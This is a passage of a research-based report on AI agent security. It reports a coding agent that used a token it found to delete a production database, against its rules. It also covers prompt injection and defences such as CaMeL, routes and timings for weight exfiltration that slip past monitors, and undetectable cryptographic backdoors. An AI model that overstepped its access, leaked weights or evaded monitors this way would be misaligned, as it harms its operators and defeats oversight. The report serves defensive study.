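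The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production volume with one request, in nine seconds. That Saturday, Crane's customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

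Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company already offered tokens restricted to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that the token in this case covered the whole account. He conceded that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

Both can be partly right. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the production volume. But Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, and none of the three narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of operation. According to Abdelwahab, only Railway's system for outside apps offers permissions that detailed.

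A 15-minute token would probably have expired before the agent found it, and with a proxy there would have been no token in a file to find. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When asked afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken, but a model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits have to be in the token system and the provider's software.

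Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups it kept off site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. The delay would help even if an agent were authorized to delete the volume, a case in which no improvement to the token would help.

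### The confused deputy

A narrow token still leaves the agent some authority, and a stranger may be able to direct how the agent uses it. Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records.

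Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to access that file and had not stolen any.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to specify which it was using. His company first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. He preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a thing and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

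Prompt injection turns the hospital's assistant into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access. The stranger who hid a line in the scanned letter uses it to direct the assistant, which can log in to the hospital's mail server when the stranger can't. HSMs, proxies and machine-bound tokens don't prevent this, because the stranger doesn't need the key.

The problem is worse for a model than for a compiler. Tymshare's compiler received the file name separately from its instructions, but a model receives the cardiologist's request and the letter as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey one part and not the other. The hospital could issue a token that allows one email to one family doctor, but software outside the model would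 then have to select the doctor without relying on text a stranger may have written.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps this decision away from the text that strangers can reach. It uses two models and an *interpreter*, a program that runs code step by step. For the cardiologist's request it would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the patient's record. It writes a short program: fetch the record, summarise it, find the family doctor's address, send the email.
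2. The interpreter runs the program and labels the record as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the record and writes the summary. The interpreter labels the summary as derived from the record.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It accepts an address from the hospital's own directory. If the address came from a scanned letter, it blocks the email or asks the cardiologist.

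The hidden line can't add a second email because the planning model never reads that line, but the line might still distort the summary. CaMeL's labels are also called capabilities, but they record where data came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities granted access.

*AgentDojo*, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and office work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result as nearly all the attacks stopped, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger loss of task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran five models in teams of agents (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Xu, Liu and Nakayama ran 15 open models, 13 of them small (*CapLite*, 2026). *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) added new attacks.

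| Test | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% | 0.2% | On a separate set of professional tasks, success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average |
| Xu and colleagues | 16.7% | 0.14% | Success without attacks fell from 59.4% to 24.9% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% success with CaMeL |

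The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the figure doesn't include the effect of blocked emails or requests for approval. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. If the record shows the patient has changed doctors, an ordinary agent can look up the new one, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the planning model included that step in advance.

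Small models often couldn't write a usable program. Xu and colleagues found that 68% of runs with one such model ended without a working program. Repeated attempts helped raise average use to about 94,000 tokens per task, from 28,000 without a defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured a similar increase with GPT-4o, to 2.8 times the input tokens for the median task. In *AttriGuard* (2026), a task on a Gemini model took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it.

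Strong models have become harder to fool, even without added defences. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the Peters-Gill test with no defence, and in *The Devil is in the Context* the older attacks failed against every configuration. But the newly constructed attacks still worked 17.5% of the time, so old tests probably overstate how safe a recent model is. A competing defence called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the new attacks, but agents using it completed 90% of the tasks. That may be the better trade-off for low-risk work. Willison objects to defences that work only most of the time because an attacker will look for the cases they miss.

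CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the result into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The repair sends data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. It stopped all the attacks in their test and reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

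Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, which has the agent's own model write the policy on what the agent may do. It let through 676 of 13,935 attacks, compared with 20 for CaMeL, and blocked many legitimate actions. Within one family of models, the success rate of attacks rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest. In their own system, CapLite, ordinary code makes the decision instead of the model. It allows a payment or an email only if the user specified the recipient and the amount in the request or confirms them. No attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

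These defences address manipulation by outsiders, but no outsider was involved at PocketOS. CaMeL trusts the planning model, so a planning model that decided to delete a volume could have written the deletion into its program, and only a policy on deletions would have stopped it.

### Standards for agent identity

In February 2026 NIST proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how an organisation can establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how an agent should prove that it acts for a particular person, and how to keep a record of its actions that nobody can alter.

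The paper mostly points to standards that companies already use. *OAuth* defines how one system gives another a token with stated permissions, so users do not have to share their passwords. *SPIFFE* gives each running program a cryptographic identity. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, relies on OAuth for authorisation. Together, these standards can express most of the payment agent's restrictions, but the hospital still has to set the 500-dollar limit and the bank still has to reject the sixth payment.

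The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A NIST post based on them warned against returning to outdated security practices in the rush to adopt agents, and noted that many of the problems are decades old. In September, NIST finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens. They cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens, according to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The agent project is less advanced. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, invites comments on a rolling basis and still lists a draft project description as future work on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

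MCP has changed faster. In June 2026 it began letting a company's central login system control which MCP servers its staff's tools may use. Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, adds that the protocol requires each token to name the server it is for, so that a server receiving one can't reuse it elsewhere. A larger revision followed in July. The Agentic AI Foundation highlights refresh tokens and *incremental authorisation*, in which an agent starts with few permissions and requests more as the work requires. Both suit agents that keep working long after the user has left, but by then nobody is watching the agents renew their access.

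For example, Railway's MCP server has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach. The agent then gets short-lived tokens, and none are stored on disk. The server also limits the agent to a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. But an agent using this server would not have needed the token that Crane's agent found.

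### Do tight limits make an agent useless?

People buy agents to handle work that nobody has planned in detail, so limiting an agent to actions someone foresaw removes much of its value. The CaMeL results support this objection, since a hospital would be unlikely to keep an assistant whose success rate fell from 59% to 25%, however safe it was.

However, those losses come mainly from restricting how the agent plans. Limiting the damage it can do often causes smaller losses. Suppose the hospital pays 150 invoices a day, 140 of them under 500 dollars. The agent can pay those alone and pass the other ten to a clerk, which still saves most of the work. The 15-minute token adds almost no work, since software renews it unless there is a problem. The hospital should also cap the daily total for each supplier, because an agent trying to complete its task might otherwise split a 2,000-dollar invoice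 into payments under 500 dollars.

If the limit were 20 dollars, the clerk would have to approve nearly every invoice and would soon stop reading them. A person can give ten approvals a day some thought, but probably not 150. The paper that introduced CaMeL acknowledges this problem, which it calls user fatigue. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged.

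Delays and undo periods restrict an agent less than approvals do. If deletions can be undone for 48 hours, the agent can delete a volume immediately and keep working, and a person needs to step in only if the deletion was a mistake. Payments are harder to reverse, but the hospital could hold the first payment to any new supplier until the next morning.

An agent that repairs the hospital's servers at night is harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance which server will fail or which command will fix it. Incremental authorisation helps only if someone is awake to approve each request by the agent for more access, or if the hospital trusts software to approve it. If the agent gets an administrator's credentials instead, the hospital relies on the model's judgement while those credentials remain valid.

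## Can a model leak its own weights from a protected system?

An agent with an administrator's credentials may be able to copy files, and an AI company's most valuable files are its models' weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the company's monitoring or safeguards. If a model sent out its own weights, a copy could keep running where the company couldn't switch it off.

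A model can't normally read its own weights. The weights process the text it is given but aren't part of that text, so the model can't recite them, much as people can't list the strengths of the connections in their own brains. To leak its weights, a model needs a flaw in the serving software, a tool that reaches the weight files, or an accomplice with access to them.

### Which routes encryption closes

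Suppose the AI company that serves the hospital also uses its model as a coding agent. The agent finds the weights in cloud storage and copies them. If the company encrypted the files and the agent isn't authorised to decrypt them, it has copied only ciphertext. The agent might then start its own version of the serving program and request the data key from the key server. Attested key release blocks this, because the program's measurements aren't on the approved list.

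| Route | Does encryption at rest close it? | Does attested key release close it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies the stored weights | Yes, unless it also gets the key | It helps, by keeping the key from unapproved programs |
| The agent runs an altered serving program | Not by itself | Yes |
| The approved serving program has a flaw | No | No |
| Training left an unencrypted copy | No | No |
| An accomplice edits the key server's policy | No | No |

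A bug in an approved enclave program can expose the decrypted weights, as with the outdated loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about. A coding agent that helps write the program could introduce such a bug, by mistake or on purpose, and reviewers could miss it.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes a flaw in Google's Vertex AI, a platform for serving models. If a team deployed a poisoned model from a public repository, that model could copy out the team's other models and *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. An outsider has to prepare the poisoned model, so this isn't a case of a model acting on its own.

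*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) lists ways weights can leak without passing through the serving system. A developer with valid credentials can upload a copy to outside storage, or a training job can save intermediate copies where everyone on a shared cluster can read them. An agent working with a developer's credentials could use either route.

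### Why the output channel stays open

The hospital needs its summaries, so the enclave has to send data out. An attacker who controls the serving software can use the answers to send pieces of the weights to a customer account they opened.

Encryption protects the model's answers in transit, whatever they contain. A firewall between the enclave and the internet receives only ciphertext, so it can't distinguish a patient summary from part of the model's weights. If only the enclave and the customer can decrypt the answers, the AI company's staff can't inspect them either. As Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) write in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, a company can monitor and limit this channel but can't close it completely.

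### How long a leak would take

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up

10¹² × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits.

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072, which is 2¹⁷, can carry at most 17 bits. The whole model therefore needs at least

8 × 10¹² / 17 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹¹ tokens.

One stream at 100 tokens a second would take about 149 years to leak the weights, while a large service producing a million tokens a second would take 5.4 days.

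Text reaches 17 bits per token only if every token is equally likely, and such text is gibberish. Readable text carries far less because much of it is predictable. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* by compressing real chatbot conversations. If sender and receiver have the same language model, the sender can leave out most of what the model would predict. The text shrank to 18% of its maximum with an ordinary model, and to 9% with models adapted to the topic.

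Those figures reduce the 17-bit ceiling to about 1.5 to 3 bits per token, so the leak would take 30 to 60 days instead of 5.4. This still assumes the attacker controls every answer and uses each answer's full capacity. An attacker who controlled only 1% of the traffic would need 8 to 17 years.

### Compression and partial copies

An attacker can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. AI companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their versions have to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the time in days as

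T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the output per user per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of the output that can carry stolen data. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, an attacker with 200,000 accounts, and a share of one tenth. Their formula then gives these times:

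| What each account receives per day | Without compression | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

If the company has a 0.1% chance each day of noticing the theft, an attacker using text has a 0.25% chance of finishing without compression and an 83% chance with it. Assuming a constant daily chance is a simplification, because a busier attacker is probably easier to notice.

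The evidence for such strong compression comes from small models. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about fourteenfold, and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they compressed a model with 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits per weight and retrained it on much less text, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%.

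By one estimate, larger models may compress more than a hundredfold. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals. The researchers didn't test whether the compressed model still worked well.

The trillion-weight model above has less room for compression because it already uses 8 bits per weight. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would reduce the 30 to 60 days to between 4 and 9.

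An attacker could also stop early, since copying a tenth of the weights takes a tenth of the time. But Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a missing layer breaks the computation unless the attacker can train a replacement. Adapters are an exception because they are small and the attacker may already have the public model they modify.

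### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights also helps the defender. A customer database might fit in a few gigabytes, but a large model can take up terabytes. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt proposed capping the total data that leaves a company's inference servers. An attacker may then be unable to get the weights out even after taking over every server. The device enforcing the cap only has to count bytes, so it works on encrypted traffic.

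Anthropic included such limits in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it activated in May 2025. Its systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. According to Anthropic's report, the protections also require two people to approve certain actions and control which software can run on staff computers. They target non-state attackers.

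A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so the method depends on a company's normal output being roughly the size of the weights. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined a 0.64-terabyte model leaking 128 bytes of its weights per session. Leaking all of them would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or five and a half months at a billion.

The company can also compress its answers before encrypting them and set the limit just above their compressed size. An attacker sending gibberish, which doesn't compress, would then hit the limit and again need the 30 to 60 days. For services that produce images or speech, Brown and colleagues suggest generating these on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

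Rinberg and Carrell's team also tested a far stricter limit of 10 bits per request. A small model drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, a large model sends back only the ten answers, and the small model revises its draft. At that rate, leaking the trillion-weight model would take 800 billion requests.

On easier tests, this help let the small model solve 23 to 72% of the problems that only the large model could solve without it. On harder tests, the figure was 7 to 38%. Much of the gain on easier tests came from the questioning itself, because the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. The large model also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use. The hospital probably couldn't get a good patient summary this way.

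No practical limit on outgoing traffic can stop a key from leaving, because a 256-bit key fits in 85 to 170 tokens of readable text, about one paragraph. Rinberg and Karvonen's team describe an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights and needs only the key. The company therefore has to protect its backups and keys separately, in addition to limiting outgoing traffic.

If the weights leak, a *forensic watermark* could help the company trace the theft. Brown and colleagues hid 128 bits in one layer of a model, enough to record where and when a copy was in use. The watermark survived further training, but they didn't test whether someone could remove it deliberately.

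### Recomputing the answers

An AI company can also check an answer by running the same model again. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the serving software uses a random number to choose one. With the same weights, input and *seed* (the value that determines the random numbers), a second run should nearly always choose the same tokens. If the serving software changed the answer to carry stolen data, the second run will differ.

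Rinberg and Karvonen's team turned this into a security check:

1. A trusted server records every input and output, with the seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random, so that the attacker can't know which ones it will check.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each recorded answer and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
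4. It scores every token that differs by how likely the difference is to come from harmless numerical noise.

The noise arises because computers round numbers, and graphics processors don't always add them in the same order. Checking is cheaper than generating because the server can process a finished answer in one pass. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, checking n random messages finds at least one of them with probability

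1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which reaches 99% at about 460 messages. One odd message may not be proof, however, so a real system would check more.

The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, slowing a leak by a factor of more than 200. The team estimates that leaking a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about a day. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

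Cryptography can support the check. Hashes and signatures can reveal whether someone changed the records, and the verification server can run in an enclave to protect the customer prompts it reads. The method also assumes that the attacker can't choose the seed or send data out by other means, such as the timing of messages.

The check protects against altered serving software, but according to the paper, it provides no defence if a model reveals its weights as "intended behavior". Suppose an agent opens an unencrypted weights file with a tool and repeats the contents in its answer. The recorded input includes the file's contents, so the second run produces the same answer and the check passes. The company would need other defences, such as keeping the file where the agent can't open it, using a filter that flags long strings of numbers, or relying on the limit on outgoing data.

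The 2025 paper left open how to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a running score that starts at 1. In simplified form, the monitor multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how much one answer can change the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The alarm goes off at 200, so four suspicious answers in a row are enough. The full method averages seven such scores and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as honest traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set q.

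In tests on four models with simulated sequences of 250 answers, the monitor caught every leak when the attacker didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A monitor that immediately raised an alarm for each token the 2025 rule labelled dangerous missed all of these leaks and flagged every harmless sequence.

Attackers who knew the seed and leaked slowly were harder to catch. On one model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in every sequence. At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would take more than eight years to leak the trillion-weight model, or about 14 months if the attacker compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of 280 tokens each.

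*DiFR* (2025), a companion method by Karvonen and colleagues, uses similar recomputation to check whether a provider ran the model and settings it promised.

### Copying through the front door

Outsiders can also learn about a model from its answers, without breaking in. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models through the public interface for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. Encrypting the connection didn't protect the layer, because the researchers were the customers receiving the answers. Companies can make such attacks harder by withholding the scores and sending only text.

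A competitor may not need the weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it behaves similarly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies routinely apply to their own models, but says these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

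A limit designed to protect weights probably wouldn't stop distillation. A service producing a million tokens a second could write 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each in less than five hours. Recomputing the answers would also find nothing wrong, because the model did write them. Rinberg and Karvonen's team recommend limiting how much each customer can ask and verifying the identity of heavy users. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals, so a company still has good reason to protect the weights.

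## Does proving which model is running show that it is safe?

A hospital that sends records to an outside model needs to know whether the model that answers is the one it tested. Someone with the weights can check by recomputing the answers, but the hospital has only the returned text, and a smaller model can also write a convincing summary. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes how a provider can save money unnoticed by switching to a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights more coarsely than advertised, skipping layers, dropping the start of a long document or reusing the answer to a similar request. An attacker may also have altered the weights.

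Signatures, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can each help establish which model is in use. They differ in what they prove and whom the hospital has to trust.

### Signing the files

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool works with models of any size and file format. The developer signs a hash of the model's files, and the hospital checks the signature before using them. OpenSSF says signing matters because the team that trains a model usually doesn't deploy it.

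Developers can sign a model with an ordinary private key or through Sigstore, which ties the signature to an online identity. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model specifies which identity should have signed it and which login provider confirms that identity.

A valid signature proves that the files are identical to the ones the key holder signed. The hospital still has to trust the hash function, the signer and whoever guards the key or the login. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* describes both attackers who replace a model with malware and models trained on poisoned data. A signature check would catch the replacement, but a developer who doesn't know the data was poisoned will sign the model trained on it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore claims too much when it says a signature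 confirms that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators".

Signing works best when the hospital runs the model files itself. If the model stays on the provider's servers, the hospital has no files to check.

### Attesting to the loaded weights

An enclave can cover that case. Its loader hashes the weights as it reads them and includes the hash in the attestation. The attestation proves that a genuine chip ran an approved program and that the program reported loading weights with that hash. The hospital then encrypts its prompts to that enclave.

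The hospital now has to trust the chip maker, the firmware, the loader's code and everyone with physical access to the machine. A faulty loader could hash one model and run another, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a false hash. Song adds that this approach ties the provider to particular confidential-computing GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

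Attestation and signing can work together. The Agentic AI Foundation article on the Weight Custody Manifest describes an optional link to OpenSSF signatures, which would let a hospital trace the weights from the developer's signature to the enclave that holds them.

### Proving the computation

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value computed from the weights that it can't later match to different weights. For each answer, it then proves that

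y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the seed for random choices, F the model's computation and W the weights behind the commitment. The hospital checks the proof without seeing W.

Checking can take much less work than computing because random tests catch errors cheaply. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. If each has n rows and n columns, repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers v and test whether

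C × v = A × (B × v),

which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 4,096, that is some 1,400 times fewer. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, designed so that the checker doesn't need the tables.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving that answers came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proved the source of answers from three smaller models. The table compares these systems with zkLLM, an earlier system, using figures from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

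| System | Model | Text covered by one run | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One inference | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

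Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much, which costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

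The hospital could reduce the cost by waiting until the answers arrive and then asking for proofs of a random 1% of its requests. At FlashProve's usual overhead, this would add about 72% to the GPU bill. If the provider used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, and each proof reliably exposed the switch, the hospital would have about a 0.5% chance of missing it in 50 checks.

A proof may cover less than the whole answer. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default checks only the model's single most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts an answer short, the shortened answer still passes verification. Sable checks every token, the sampling and where the answer stops.

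Both systems avoid rounding noise by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which noticeably changes the output. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Unless the provider serves the whole-number version, the proof describes a slightly different model from the one that answered.

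Song's system instead accepts ordinary arithmetic, with an allowance for rounding, and checks randomly chosen steps. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. If at least half is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider could keep retrying until the checks missed the errors, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. Song ran the complete proof on a model with 0.6 billion weights in 450 seconds.

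Some checks take less computation, but only people who have the model's weights can run them. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, derived from the model's internal values, and detected every change of prompt or numerical precision in its tests. Solberg notes that whoever runs the check needs the model, so a customer of a closed service can't use it.

| Method | What it proves | What the hospital must trust | Does it expose a cheaper model on the provider's servers? |
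|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | The key holder signed exactly these files | The signer, the key's security and the hash function | No |
| Attested hash | An approved program on a genuine chip loaded weights with this hash | The chip maker, firmware, loader and physical security | Yes, if nobody has broken the attestation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the checked output | The cryptography and the checking program | Yes, for the output it covers |

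With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital doesn't have to trust the provider or the chip maker, but it still relies on complicated software. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match.

### A valid proof of a harmful answer

Any of these methods can expose weights that someone altered after the developer signed or committed to them, but none of them assesses what the weights do. A developer can hash a harmful model, sign its files or publish a commitment to it in the same way as for a harmless one.

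The assistant that learned to send full records to whichever clinic replies fastest passes every check, because it did what it learned to do. The developer signed that model, the enclave attests to the expected hash, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that those weights produced the email request. Song excludes a related case from his system's guarantees, in which the model itself strategically shortens its reasoning.

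The hospital therefore has to test the model's behaviour separately. Testing can miss a *backdoor*, which changes a model's behaviour only when it receives a particular input, the *trigger*. Cryptography can make the trigger practically impossible for a tester to find.

### A signature check hidden in a model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor with a digital signature. For a model that reads scans and decides which patients need an urgent appointment, the construction works roughly as follows.

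1. The trainer creates a private signing key and a public verification key.
2. They train an ordinary model f and add a component that checks signatures with the verification key.
3. The component treats most of each scan as a message m. It looks for a signature s in details too faint to matter, such as the last digits of some pixel values.
4. If s is a valid signature on m, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives f's answer.

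In symbols, for a scan x,

f′(x) = the trainer's chosen answer, if Verify(m, s) succeeds; f(x), otherwise.

The trainer can sign any patient's scan and hide the signature in the pixels. The scan looks unchanged, but the patient moves to the front of the queue.

The paper proves that this method can add a backdoor to any machine-learning model, and that nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor through *black-box* testing (submitting inputs and looking at outputs). The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. To find an input on which f and f′ disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature. If that takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a tester who tries a billion scans a second would need about 10²² years.

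The black-box theorem doesn't cover testers who can read the weights, because they might notice the signature checker. In the paper's separate *white-box* result, the backdoor stays undetectable even to a tester with the architecture, weights and training data. This result applies only to certain algorithms that learn over *random features*. These algorithms transform each input with randomly chosen functions, then train a simple classifier on the results.

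The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look random but contain a hidden direction, and a small change to the input along that direction changes the answer. For one algorithm, the proof relies on the hardness of continuous learning with errors, which follows from the hardness of certain lattice problems. For another, a simple network with one hidden layer, it relies on there being no efficient way to find a certain sparse pattern in noise. If AI found a fast method for solving the lattice problems, that method might expose the first kind of backdoor, but it would also threaten the newer public-key encryption.

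Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The black-box theorem supports this for testers who can only query the model. For testers who have the weights, the paper proves it only for models trained with random-feature algorithms, which are far simpler than the language model in the hospital's assistant.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

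*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some tasks a defender can remove or neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, such as a risk score that adds up weighted test results with no fixed starting amount. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The hospital picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Adding r scrambles any signature an attacker hid in x, so the trigger doesn't work. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. The hospital can repeat the process with different values of r and take the median result.

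This works because the correct answers follow a known pattern, no matter how the attacker built the model. The researchers have methods for linear and polynomial functions and for another class with a suitable mathematical structure. A patient summary has no such structure, so the hospital can't add random noise to a medical record and then subtract its effect from the resulting text.

### Seven edited neurons

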